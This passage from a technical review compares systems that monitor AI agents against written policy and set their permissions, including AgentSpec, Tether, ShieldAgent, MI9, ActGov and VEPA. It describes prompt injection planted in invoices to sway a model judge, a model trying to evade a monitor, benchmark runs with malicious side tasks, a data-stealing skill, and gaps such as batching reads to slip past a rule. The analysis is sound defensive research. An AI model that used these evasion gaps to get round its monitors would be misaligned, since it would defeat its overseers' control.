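Using models to translate rules mainly saves time and lets more people take part. Habib and colleagues processed all 714 sentences in about 20 minutes on one server with two consumer graphics cards, and checked the results in another three minutes. The policy text never left the server. An expert takes much longer to write such rules by hand, and the managers who decide what an agent may do usually can't write Rego. People also make translation errors. In the datasets that Habib and colleagues used, two careful annotators sometimes disagreed even about what type of rule a sentence contained.

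Better models will probably make fewer omissions, but they can't resolve an ambiguity in the rule itself. A model translating "up to 200 euros" has to choose what the limit applies to, and the code will compile whichever reading it picks. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey of 228 companies in which incomplete or hidden requirements were the most common problem. AutoCedar's approach of asking for clarification seems right for such cases, provided the question reaches someone who can decide. AutoCedar also lets a model do the reviewing, which may be good enough for spotting mistranslations, but a model has no authority to choose the company's refund policy.

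Human sign-off is weak because people don't always check what they approve. Vatsa and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than half of developers always check AI-generated code before releasing it, and a policy owner with 700 rules to approve is unlikely to do better. Sign-off is more useful if the software first narrows down what the person has to review. It should prioritize conditions attached to permissions, because losing one widens access, while losing an exception to a prohibition usually narrows it. For example, if the code left out the exception that lets customers receive their own invoices, the agent's emails would fail and somebody would report it.

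When a company changes an existing policy, a solver can often separate changes that need a person's approval from those that may not. Cedar's tools can determine whether a new version permits anything that the old one didn't. For example, a company might lower its refund limit from 200 euros to 150 and have a model rewrite the rule. If the solver proves that the new policy permits only requests that the old one permitted, the system could install it without waiting for approval, at least where the policy imposes no duties. If the model has also dropped the condition about assigned agents, the solver will find a refund that only the new version allows, and a person can review that case. But the comparison won't reveal the missing condition if the old version lacked it too.

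## Experiments on flagging departures from policy

A monitor with a correctly translated policy and a complete trace still has to decide which actions to flag. It can apply fixed rules, compare the agent's behaviour with its past behaviour, or have a language model read the trace alongside the written policy. These methods would probably give different results on three lines of the support agent's trace.

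| Line | Fixed rules | Comparison with the past | Model reading the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: invoice emailed to the customer's private address | Flag it if the rule tests only the address | No flag, since the agent does this every day | Probably no flag, since it looks like a receipt |
| 4: 212 invoices read | No flag unless someone has set a limit | Flag it | Depends on whether the model knows about the manager's request |
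| 5: invoices uploaded to an outside service | Flag it if a rule covers uploads | Flag it, since the agent has never uploaded anything | Flag it, unless text in an invoice persuades the model otherwise |

### Trigger, check, enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for fixed rules. A rule for line 5 would look roughly like this:

```
rule @ask_before_upload
trigger
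    upload_file
check
    contains_customer_data
    !is_company_address
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that makes AgentSpec evaluate the rule, in this case a proposed upload. In other rules, it can be a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of a task. The lines under `check` are predicates, small functions that return true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". If all of them hold, AgentSpec carries out the response under `enforce`, which can be to stop the agent, ask a person, run a predefined action, or tell the agent's model to reconsider.

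AgentSpec runs inside the harness and evaluates the rule before the upload. The rule would catch line 5 but not the other five lines. It would also miss the same invoices sent by email, because its trigger covers only one tool. The rule relies on `contains_customer_data`, which someone has to write.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun first tested rules they had written by hand. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions from a benchmark, 30 in each of 25 categories, and the agent tried to run 422 programs. AgentSpec flagged 333 of these (79%). In two categories it flagged none of the 58 programs, but the code did not contain the defect the instructions had asked for. Excluding those two categories, it flagged 91%.

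The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and let another 58 through as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. Every instruction in this test was risky, so the result doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

A second test, with a robot doing household tasks, did include safe tasks. One rule let the robot pour water onto a houseplant but not onto a laptop. AgentSpec reduced the share of hazardous instructions that the robot carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero, but the share of safe tasks that it completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a third test, a self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios, using rules that earlier researchers had written for those scenarios.

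All of these test cases came from benchmarks. Wang, Poskitt and Sun don't name the model behind the tested agents. They used OpenAI's o1 to test whether a model could write the rules, and its rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some rules were too narrow, protecting only the configuration files that had appeared in o1's examples. Others were too broad. When told to prevent harmful pouring, o1 banned all pouring, even onto houseplants.

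For the household tasks, the researchers describe 95.56% in one place as the precision of the model's rules and in another as the share of risky cases stopped. Only precision is consistent with their reported recall of 70.96%, which means the rules missed about 29% of the unsafe cases.

Checking the predicates took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs lasted about 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot. Responding by asking a person or another model adds a much longer delay.

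### Rules about sequences

A rule can also cover several calls in order. Suppose the company wants a manager to approve any outgoing transfer after the agent has read a large number of invoices. A small state machine can enforce this:

- The agent starts in the state *ordinary*, where the usual rules apply.
- A call that returns more than 50 invoices moves it to *holding bulk data*.
- In *holding bulk data*, the monitor blocks and flags every email or upload.
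- A manager's approval moves the agent to *approved*, which allows one transfer and then returns it to *holding bulk data*.
- The end of the session returns it to *ordinary*.

The agent stays in the *ordinary* state through lines 1 to 3 of the trace. Line 4 moves it to *holding bulk data* without raising an alarm, so the agent can still prepare a quarterly summary. The monitor blocks line 5 and allows line 6. An agent that read the invoices 50 at a time would get past this rule, so the company would also need a running total of invoices read.

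Sequence rules can detect policy failures that don't change the outcome. Suppose the agent had skipped line 1 and paid the 45-euro refund without checking whose invoice it was. The invoice did belong to one of its own customers, so the accounts would look the same as if it had checked, but the next unchecked refund might go to the wrong person. *Near-miss* (Rabinovich and colleagues, 2026) deals with failures of this kind. A state machine that requires the agent to read an invoice before refunding it would flag the omission, if the trace records reads.

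### Labels that follow the data

A state machine records that the agent holds sensitive data but not where the agent has put it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) tracks where the data goes for agents that run commands on a Linux machine. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor has to allow the first and block the second.

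Tether gives every file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive". When the agent copies the inventory into the report, the report gets the inventory's label, and a rule that allows only public files to leave the machine then blocks the second upload. The label would also follow the data through any number of temporary files. AgentSpec keeps no such labels. Its predicates can check the agent's earlier steps, but a programmer would have to write a predicate that reconstructs the data's path.

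Reading a command often isn't enough to tell what it will do, particularly if it starts a script. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. It records the system calls and holds back network requests in a proxy, then translates the record into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits all the actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. If not, it discards both. Tether works much like the edit automaton that holds actions back until they prove legal. It can do this because file changes in a disposable layer are reversible.

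Tether tracks data conservatively. If a script reads file A and then writes file B, Tether treats B as containing data from A. It also labels the agent's working memory, so anything an agent writes after reading sensitive data may count as sensitive too.

The policy is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues had a language model write proofs of seven properties, and Lean checked them. One property is that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local machines, however long the sequence of permitted actions. The proofs can't establish that Tether has translated the system calls correctly, so they assume it. To look for translation mistakes, the researchers generated random file operations and also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get around the monitor. Gemini's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as the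 researchers closed gaps such as an unrecorded type of file link. The zero applies only to commands within Tether's scope, because the researchers also used Gemini 3.8 Flash to screen out any others.

### Tether against a model judge

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a second model decides whether a proposed command may run. They used an open-source implementation with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, and tested the judge with its default rules alone and with Tether's policy and labels added.

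The experiments used recorded runs from two benchmarks of agents doing software work, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the harmful runs, the agent had a malicious side task as well as its ordinary task.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks caught, of 199 | Harmless runs flagged, of 218 | LinuxArena: attacks caught, of 145 | Harmless runs flagged, of 1,372 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 | 5 | 145 | 69 |
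| Auto Mode, default rules | 173 | 77 | 142 | 78 |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 | 32 | 143 | 23 |

Tether caught every attack and flagged 4.7% of the harmless runs. With its default rules, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and flagged 9.7% of the harmless runs. With the written policy, Auto Mode flagged only 3.5% of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether, but missed eight more attacks than it had with its default rules, partly because it sometimes allowed requests to addresses the policy didn't permit.

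This comparison favours Tether because Sistla and colleagues kept only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, which ruled out runs with background processes or database queries. They also excluded attacks whose harm lies in the meaning of what the agent wrote, such as malicious code in a file it was allowed to edit, although these are the attacks a company would want a model judge to catch. They estimate that 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena need a model to inspect the content.

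They also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces until it stopped blocking too much harmless work. They mention no separate set of traces for the final test, so the 100% is a result on traces like those used to refine the policy. Auto Mode missed some attacks because it judged the command line, which didn't show attacks hidden inside scripts, while Tether recorded what the scripts did.

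Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and seven from connections to undeclared addresses. Sistla and colleagues consider both reasonable to flag. The other 17 are harder to defend. When an agent searches the whole disk for a word, it opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether treats it as having read them all because system calls alone can't show which contents the agent used.

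Sistla and colleagues give no delay per command. Their tracing tool slowed the experiments noticeably, and they suggest replacing it with a faster one.

### Drift and deviation

A learned baseline is a statistical description of what an agent normally does. Comparing new behaviour with the baseline requires no rules, but it detects drift from normal behaviour, which is different from breaking the policy.

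| | Policy permits it | Policy forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual for this agent | Reads a dozen invoices a day | Has copied every invoice to an outside spreadsheet since its first day |
| New for this agent | Reads 212 invoices for a quarterly summary | Uploads invoices for the first time |

A monitor that compares an agent with a baseline of its past behaviour flags unusual actions even when the policy permits them, and misses violations that are routine. If the agent has broken a rule since its first day, the baseline includes the breach, and the monitor might raise an alarm when someone fixes it. An agent that changes slowly can also escape detection if the baseline keeps updating to include its recent behaviour.

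Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose a separate baseline for each of an agent's goals. The support agent would have one for answering customers and another for preparing summaries. For continuous quantities such as response times, they use a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones. For the mix of actions they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If B is the baseline distribution, P the recent one and M the average of the two, it is

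JSD(P, B) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) over all types of action x. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose 60% of the support agent's calls are normally reads, 30% are emails and 10% are refunds. The six-line trace contains three reads, one email, one refund and one upload, which gives a divergence of about 0.11. On a harmless morning during a product recall, half of the calls might be refunds, 40% reads and 10% emails. That gives a divergence of about 0.16, so the recall looks more suspicious than the breach.

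The calculation also counts the 212-invoice read at line 4 as a single read. The baseline could detect it only if it included the number of invoices per call. What a baseline can detect therefore depends largely on what it counts, and someone has to choose that in advance, just as with a rule.

Separate baselines for each goal would help with the quarterly summary, but a task that occurs four times a year provides little data to learn from. The monitor also needs to know the agent's current goal. If the agent declares its own goal, a hijacked agent could falsely claim to be preparing a summary. Wang, Singhal and colleagues would check declared goals against the agent's behaviour and outside information. A ticket from the manager would be better evidence, provided the agent can't create tickets in that system.

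They treat drift as a reason to look more closely, not as a violation. That seems right, because legitimate work can easily produce drift.

### Extracting rules and checking them with a model

The simplest way to use a model as a judge is to give it the policy and the trace and ask whether the agent complied. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) breaks this question into smaller ones.

First, GPT-4o extracts individual policies from policy documents, each with its definitions, scope and a reference to the source. It turns these into rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, such as "approval must come before payment". It then splits up vague rules and merges duplicates, and an expert can review the result. Finally, the system groups the rules by the actions they concern, so it doesn't have to check the refund rules when the agent sends an email.

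When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant group of rules and works out which of their conditions hold. For the upload at line 5, it would need to determine whether the file contains customer data and whether the service is outside the company. It can do this by searching the agent's history, prompting a model with a yes-or-no question or calling a content filter. A program then checks each rule against the answers.

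The last step weighs the rules against each other. ShieldAgent compares two possible situations, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't, and scores each as

P ∝ exp(Σ θᵣ · 1ᵣ)

where θᵣ is the weight of rule r, learned from examples, and 1ᵣ is 1 if the situation complies with the rule and 0 if it doesn't. It allows the action if P(action) − P(no action) is at least ε, a threshold that the user sets.

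Suppose the only relevant rule forbids sending customer data outside the company, and its weight is 3. The normalised scores are 0.05 for uploading and 0.95 for not uploading. The difference is −0.90, so ShieldAgent blocks the upload. If the learned weight were 0.3, the difference would be −0.15, and a user who had set ε to −0.2 would let the upload through even though it breaks the rule. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing all of them absolutely would cause many false alarms. But the weights also mean that ShieldAgent may allow an action that the written policy absolutely prohibits.

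The ShieldAgent paper tests the system on its own benchmark of about 3,000 agent runs on six types of website. The unsafe runs came from attacks on a web agent that either planted examples in its memory or altered the pages it visited, and human annotators checked the labels. ShieldAgent and the other methods in the table all used GPT-4o and received the same policy. Each figure is the average over the two kinds of attack.

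| Method | Accuracy | Safe runs flagged | Broken rules identified | GPT-4o queries per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question about the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| One question per rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guard agent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

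ShieldAgent's headline recall of 90.1% is the share of broken rules it identified, not the share of unsafe runs it caught. If half of the runs were unsafe, its accuracy and false alarm rate imply that it caught about 87% of the unsafe ones. On three older benchmarks, its accuracy was between 87% and 94%, and it flagged 3.4% to 4.4% of safe runs.

Asking about each rule separately produced more than twice as many false alarms as asking a single question, as expected if one mistaken "yes" is enough to flag a run. ShieldAgent avoids much of this problem by checking only the relevant rules.

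In another experiment, ShieldAgent checked a web agent's actions as it worked and gave it feedback. The share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab and from 46.8% to 65.3% on shopping sites. About half of the completed GitLab tasks still broke the policy, even though ShieldAgent was over 90% accurate on recorded runs. High accuracy in a test of flagging therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will comply when given feedback.

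GPT-4o is old, and a current model would probably do better with a single question, but the Auto Mode results suggest that the trade-off still exists.

### MI9 and its simulated test

MI9, from a team at the bank Barclays, combines several of these methods. Adapters first translate the records of existing agent software into a common format for events. The format covers tool calls, "cognitive" events such as setting a goal or reading from memory, and "coordination" events such as starting another agent or asking a person for help. Some software exposes all three kinds of event, but some exposes little beyond tool calls, which leaves gaps in MI9's records.

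A risk index determines how closely MI9 monitors each agent. Someone scores the agent from 0 to 3 on each of 12 questions about its autonomy, its ability to adapt and its memory, and the index is the total divided by 36. An agent with a total of 20 has an index of 0.56 and falls in the third of four tiers.

State machines check sequences of events. In one of the paper's examples, a call to a bank transfer tool moves the machine to *pending approval*, and a manager then has 60 seconds to approve. If no approval arrives, MI9 reports a violation. Unless something holds the money during those 60 seconds, MI9 will detect an unapproved transfer only after the bank has made it.

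Wang, Singhal and colleagues also claim that events arriving late can cause missed violations but never false alarms. That can't be true of this rule, because if the manager approves in time but the record of the approval is delayed longer than MI9 allows for, the machine will report a violation that didn't happen.

Violations and drift both feed into a choice between four levels of containment:

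1. **More monitoring.** The agent keeps working, with extra logging and human checks on risky decisions.
2. **No new plans.** It can finish its current task but can't set new goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. **Fewer tools.** MI9 revokes some tools or replaces them with read-only versions.
4. **Isolation.** The agent continues in a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but simulated results.

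For the support agent, the unusual read at line 4 might lead to the first level and the upload at line 5 to the third. Wang, Singhal and colleagues prefer these steps to shutting an agent down, because stopping a trading agent halfway through a transaction could expose the bank to losses.

MI9's reported detection rate was 99.81% of violations in 1,033 scenarios, compared with 93.98% for a combination of OpenTelemetry and Open Policy Agent and 68.52% for one that used the tracing service LangSmith instead. Its reported false positive rate was 0.0121%, measured as the share of its detections that were false. This isn't comparable with the rates for Tether and ShieldAgent, which are shares of harmless runs.

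These results are hard to take as evidence about a working system. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the monitoring logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them. The figures appear to reflect a model's predictions of what each system would detect. The scenarios also used MI9's own event format, including the cognitive events that the two competitors didn't use.

Synthetic scenarios can include rare failures and can be repeated exactly, but they contain only the kinds of behaviour that their author, here a model, thought of. They can't show how often real agents produce strange but harmless sequences, which largely determines the number of false alarms. They also can't show whether the adapters would lose events or how a real agent would react to losing a tool. The evaluation has no separate result for drift detection, so it provides no evidence that the baselines work.

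Even in this simulation, MI9 stopped only 57.8% of attempted violations before they were complete. It detected most of the others without preventing them, which for line 5 would mean reporting the violation after 212 invoices had left the company.

### The running cost of judging traces

Suppose again that a company's agents take a million actions a month, in tasks of 20 actions each. AgentSpec's checks, at 2.8 milliseconds per action, would take about 47 minutes of computing time. ShieldAgent, at its benchmark speed, would need about 450 hours and half a million queries to GPT-4o to judge the 50,000 tasks. Asking a single question about each task would take 90 hours and 50,000 queries.

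Computers can run these checks in parallel, so the delay for each agent matters more than the total time. Half a minute is acceptable before a large refund, but too long before every command from a coding agent that runs hundreds an hour. ShieldAgent's reported savings of 64.7% in queries and 58.2% in time are relative to asking about every rule separately. It needs ten times as many queries and five times as much time as asking a single question.

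A company can reduce this time by applying fixed rules first and sending a model only the tasks that the rules leave undecided. If the rules settled 95% of the tasks, ShieldAgent would need about 23 hours for the rest. But any violation that the rules passed as compliant would never reach the model.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

Supporters of fixed rules value them mainly because the same trace always produces the same result, so a company can test a rule and know how it will behave later. Sistla and colleagues found that Auto Mode could give different verdicts on the same run. They also argue that each way to evade a formal monitor has a specific cause that a programmer can fix, while a judge with a revised prompt may still fail on similar cases.

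One objection is that a repeatable rule also repeats its mistakes. If no rule covers data hidden in a calendar invitation, the monitor will miss it every time, and an attacker who discovers the gap can keep using it. A model might recognise the leak even if nobody had thought of calendar invitations. Supporters of rules can reply that the monitor could block whatever the rules don't cover. Sistla and colleagues show that Tether could intercept another 36.3% of the runs in one benchmark and 71.5% in the other by blocking all background processes and database connections. But it would intercept those runs whether or not they were harmful, and many software projects need a database.

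The more serious objection to a model judge is that it reads text an attacker may have written. An attacker could write in an invoice's notes that the finance department has approved the spreadsheet service, which might mislead a model but wouldn't affect a policy engine. Splitting the judgement into narrow questions, as Chen and colleagues do, makes such tricks harder without ruling them out, because a model still has to decide whether an approval exists. The company could take approvals only from a record the agent can't write to. It could also hide the invoice text from the judge, though that would make it harder for the judge to tell whether the upload contained customer data.

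Fixed rules don't avoid this problem entirely, because a model may have to compute a predicate such as `contains_customer_data`. Fixed rules are clearly better for enforcing a refund limit or a list of permitted addresses, where a model would add errors and delay for no benefit. No rule can determine whether line 3 is a receipt or a leak until someone has settled what the policy means, but a model can at least identify the case and pass it to a person.

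When a company uses both, text that deceives the model can't unlock anything the rules forbid, as long as the model can only add flags and can't cancel a rule's block. Tether already combines policies this way. Once a required policy denies an action, no other policy can permit it. The disadvantage is that false alarms add up. On the two benchmarks above, Tether and the policy-aware Auto Mode together would have flagged up to 129 of the 1,590 harmless runs, or 8%. That might be tolerable if a flag only delays one call by a few minutes, but much less so if the agent loses a permission.

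## Experiments on setting and adjusting permissions automatically

A wrong change to an agent's permissions affects every later task, so it matters how the system chooses the new permissions. Researchers have tested three sources of information for making that choice.

| Source | What it offers for the support agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The task description | A customer wants a refund, so the agent needs to read an invoice and pay | Needs that emerge during the work |
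| Past traces | The agent has issued refunds most days and has never deleted an invoice | Rare needs, and whether past actions were necessary |
| Feedback on errors | Staff mark a blocked receipt as a mistake | Errors that nobody noticed |

### Permissions from the task description

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a small model could choose an agent's permissions by reading its task. The test used 600 task prompts for a fictional company with six departments. Each prompt was labeled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan weighted the four riskiest permissions at 3, eight others at 2 and the remaining three at 1, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31.

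A role ceiling limits an agent to the permissions its department may need. On the 100 test prompts, this removed 27.9% of the exposure. Noyan then added a classifier that predicts which permissions each task requires. The classifier is a language model with 355 million parameters, trained on the other 500 prompts. Granting a permission only if both the ceiling and the classifier allowed it removed 84.4% of the exposure.

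The baseline is an agent with all 15 permissions, which makes any restriction look like an improvement. The measure also counts every removal as a gain, even if the task needed the permission, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The classifier alone removed 84.2%. The ceiling added 0.2 points, all from two tasks that lost a permission they needed. Noyan's figures imply that the classifier's correct grants had an average weight of about 4.4, so a perfect classifier could have removed at most 86%.

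The number of under-grants is a better measure of whether a company could use the system. The classifier alone left 21% of tasks without at least one permission they needed, and adding the ceiling raised this to 23%. Before the experiments, Noyan had set targets of under 10% for under-grants and at least 0.90 for precision, and no setting met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model given six examples, under-granted in only 11% of tasks. But it gave 42% of tasks a permission they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small classifier at the same thresholds. The test used only 100 prompts, so the 21% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

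Suppose a company's agents receive 1,000 tasks a day and a person takes two minutes to resolve each case of missing permissions. This work takes seven hours a day if 21% of tasks have missing permissions, and a little under four hours if 11% do.

Permissions to read databases, email and the internal wiki accounted for 58% of over-grants. Under-grants were spread almost evenly across twelve permissions, so no single fix would remove most of them. Noyan argues that better classifiers won't help much, because a permission such as "read databases" covers both harmless and dangerous uses. The support agent's billing token has the same problem.

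Noyan also wrote fixed rules prohibiting risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. These rules never took effect when applied after the classifier. Without the classifier, they reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent held both permissions but needed only one. Noyan concludes that such a rule should apply when an agent tries to use the second permission, but nobody has tested that version yet.

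All the prompts describe legitimate tasks, so the results don't show how the classifier would perform under attack. Setting permissions before the agent starts work protects the classifier from instructions planted in invoices the agent reads later. But a support agent's task often begins with an email from a customer, so a stranger may write the task description. Noyan acknowledges that a manipulated description would lead the classifier to grant too much access.

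### Automatic narrowing and approved widening

If some of an agent's initial permissions are likely to be wrong, the system needs a way to change them. Progent, as mentioned earlier, narrows an agent's policy automatically but widens it only with approval. Its policies are rules about tools and their arguments. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Progent uses a solver to determine whether an update narrows or widens the set of calls the agent may make.

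An update that only narrows the policy, such as the lower refund limit discussed earlier, can take effect immediately. Someone has to approve an update that removes the right to send email but adds the right to upload files. The agent has no more permissions than before, but it can now make a call that it couldn't make under the old policy.

This rule prevents a model's mistake from giving an agent more access. It doesn't reduce under-grants, each of which leads to a request for approval. If Noyan's classifier set the initial permissions, about one task in five would need such a request.

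Zhang and colleagues compared Progent with ActGov, their own system, which prepares and checks a policy before deployment. They used two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. AgentDojo has fairly predictable office, banking and travel tasks. In AgentDyn, the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions that it finds while working. The table gives the range of results across four models, with completion measured on tasks without an attack.

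| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65–88% | 3.1–6.9% | 47–77% | 3.6–11.1% |
| Progent | 39–82% | 0–0.8% | 3–22% | 1.1–2.9% |
| ActGov | 61–76% | 0% | 43–67% | 0.4–0.7% |

Progent stopped most attacks on both benchmarks, but on AgentDyn it also kept agents from completing most of their tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, found a similar tradeoff on 114 retail tasks such as returns and exchanges. Progent reduced the number of runs containing an unsafe change from 26 to 12 across three models, but it also lowered task completion by 17 to 25 percentage points.

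Each team compared Progent with its own system. The scores also don't measure how well people would judge requests for wider permissions, the part of the design that matters most when the first policy is too narrow.

Conseca generates policies to suit the context and, according to Noyan, writes one each time the agent tries an action. That could help with tasks whose needs become clear only as the agent works, but it also gives a model many more chances to write a bad policy.

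### Permissions from past traces

Policy mining infers rules that would explain a set of access records. If a hospital's records show that only cardiology nurses open heart patients' files, a mining program should find the rule that only cardiology nurses may open them.

More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, tested whether Google's Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT could work out access rules from existing permissions. They generated random users, resources and attributes, along with a set of hidden rules. They then gave the models a record of which user could access which resource and asked them to recover a short set of rules. The models did well on small systems. As the number of users and resources grew, their accuracy fell, as did their precision, meaning that more of the access they granted was wrong. Their policies also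 became much longer than necessary.

Newer models can probably handle larger systems, but mining would still aim to reproduce the access in the data. A policy mined from the agent's current permissions will therefore preserve every over-grant, and one mined from traces will include any deviation that nobody removed. More and Sural's data also marked every forbidden combination as forbidden, whereas a real trace has no entry for an action the agent never tried.

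*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether an action is necessary by repeating the task without it. The paper studies skills, packages of instructions and scripts that people download to extend an agent. One real skill is presented as a tool for recording a user's working sessions and drawing a chart of them, but its instructions also direct the agent to collect network settings and command history and send them to an outside Telegram account.

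SkillScope maps a skill's instructions and code as a graph and uses it to generate requests a user might make. It then replays each request with a suspicious action removed or disabled. If the required steps still happen and the user still gets what they asked for, the action was unnecessary. SkillScope also counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it.

SkillScope achieved an F1 score of 94.5% on 200 skills that the researchers had labelled by hand. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 100% is perfect. The researchers also examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590, or nearly 10%. In another test, SkillScope rewrote skills so that over-privileged actions would run only when a task called for them. This reduced over-privileged actions by 88.6%, and the agent still completed all the legitimate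 tasks.

Replaying a task without one of the agent's permissions can show that the permission is unnecessary, even if the agent uses it often. Suppose the support agent uploads invoices to an outside spreadsheet every time it adds up a customer's spending. A usage record would make the upload permission look essential, but a replay without the upload would produce the same total.

The method could also classify a safeguard as unnecessary. The 45-euro refund would succeed whether or not the agent first checked whose invoice it was paying, so the replay will make this error unless it treats the check as a required step. Replay also needs a test environment, since the company can't pay a real refund twice. Even then, the generated requests may not include rare tasks. Wu and colleagues partly allow for this by putting conditions on the actions instead of deleting them.

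### Finding rules that are too strict

ActGov also uses traces, but to test a policy before anyone depends on it. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 drafted rules from descriptions of the tools, traces of harmless tasks and records of attacks that earlier drafts had failed to stop. A solver then looked for a case that satisfied

∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

where r is a record describing a proposed action, v is a decision, P the policy and A a fixed security requirement. In words, the solver searches all valid records for a decision that follows the policy but breaks the requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules, as in AutoCedar.

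This search finds policies that are too loose but can miss ones that are too strict, so ActGov uses the harmless traces to find those. Suppose a draft rule stops the support agent from sending any email after reading an invoice. The solver finds no leak to a third party, so the rule passes. But in the trace, the agent sent customer 88 a receipt at 10:05, which the rule would have blocked. The model can then narrow the rule, and the solver checks the new version. An administrator reviews the final policy, which stays fixed while the agent works.

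The policies didn't transfer well to other work. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 76.7% of AgentDyn's tasks without a defence, 60% with a policy developed on AgentDyn, and 10% with a policy developed on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded with the AgentDojo policy, so a company that tracked only attacks would have missed the drop in completed tasks. The 60% may be optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues divided combinations of task and attack between development and testing, and some user tasks may have appeared in both.

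Another experiment used a shorter process without human review and half of the development data. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, whichever model wrote the policy, but task completion ranged from 28% to 53%. Policies with almost identical security scores can therefore differ greatly in how much work they block. The number of rounds, the amount of data and the policy-writing model all changed along with the review, so comparing the two processes doesn't show how much the human reviewers contributed.

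### Rules that gain and lose authority

A fixed policy stays the same even when its use reveals mistakes. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step system that revises its rules using feedback on whether each action should have gone ahead.

1. **Parse the action.** A language model turns it into a record with fields such as the actor, the data, the recipient and the authorisation.
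2. **Propose edits.** After a batch of feedback, a larger model suggests adding, deleting, rewriting, splitting or merging rules.
3. **Verify them.** A program rejects invalid rules, and any two rules that would give opposite decisions on the same record. It returns the conflicting case to the model.
4. **Choose a policy.** The program tests up to 30 candidates on past cases. It selects one that corrects mistakes without spoiling too many decisions that were right.
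5. **Activate rules with enough evidence.** A verified rule has no effect on the agent until enough labelled cases support it. If later cases contradict it, VEPA deactivates it.

After the upload at 10:24, the model might propose a rule that blocks sending confidential data to any outside recipient. If staff mark the 10:05 receipt as correct, that case contradicts the rule. An edit could exempt customers who receive their own invoices, but only if the record already has a field that shows this, because VEPA can add rules but not fields.

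If a rule has s supporting cases and c contradictions, VEPA represents its unknown error rate by the distribution

Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

and activates the rule when the median is at most 5%. With no contradictions, the median is 1 − 0.5^(1/(s+1)), which first falls below 5% at 13 supporting cases. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 cases, and two raise it to about 51.

Thirteen cases is a low threshold because, with the median, VEPA's own statistical model gives only about an even chance that the rule's true error rate is below 5%. Being 95% confident would take 58 supporting cases and no contradictions. Nguyen and colleagues chose the lower threshold so that rules would become active sooner. They also acknowledge that the cases that led the model to propose a rule count as evidence for it, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A company could avoid this by counting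 only cases that arrive after the proposal.

It can also be dangerous for a rule to lose authority. If a refusal rule has 20 supporting cases, one wrong label is enough to deactivate it, and the company's chosen fallback then handles the actions the rule used to block. VEPA also learns rules that permit actions, so it can loosen restrictions without asking anyone. In the experiments, these rules needed no more evidence than refusal rules. The two thresholds are separate settings, and a company would have good reason to require far more evidence, or a person's approval, before a rule can permit actions.

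The researchers tested VEPA on recorded agent runs from three safety benchmarks, with feedback on half of the cases. They compared it with LiSA and AGrail, which store what they learn as text for a language model to read. The table shows F1 scores (1 is perfect) at the end of the combined test.

| Feedback | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10% of labels reversed at random | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
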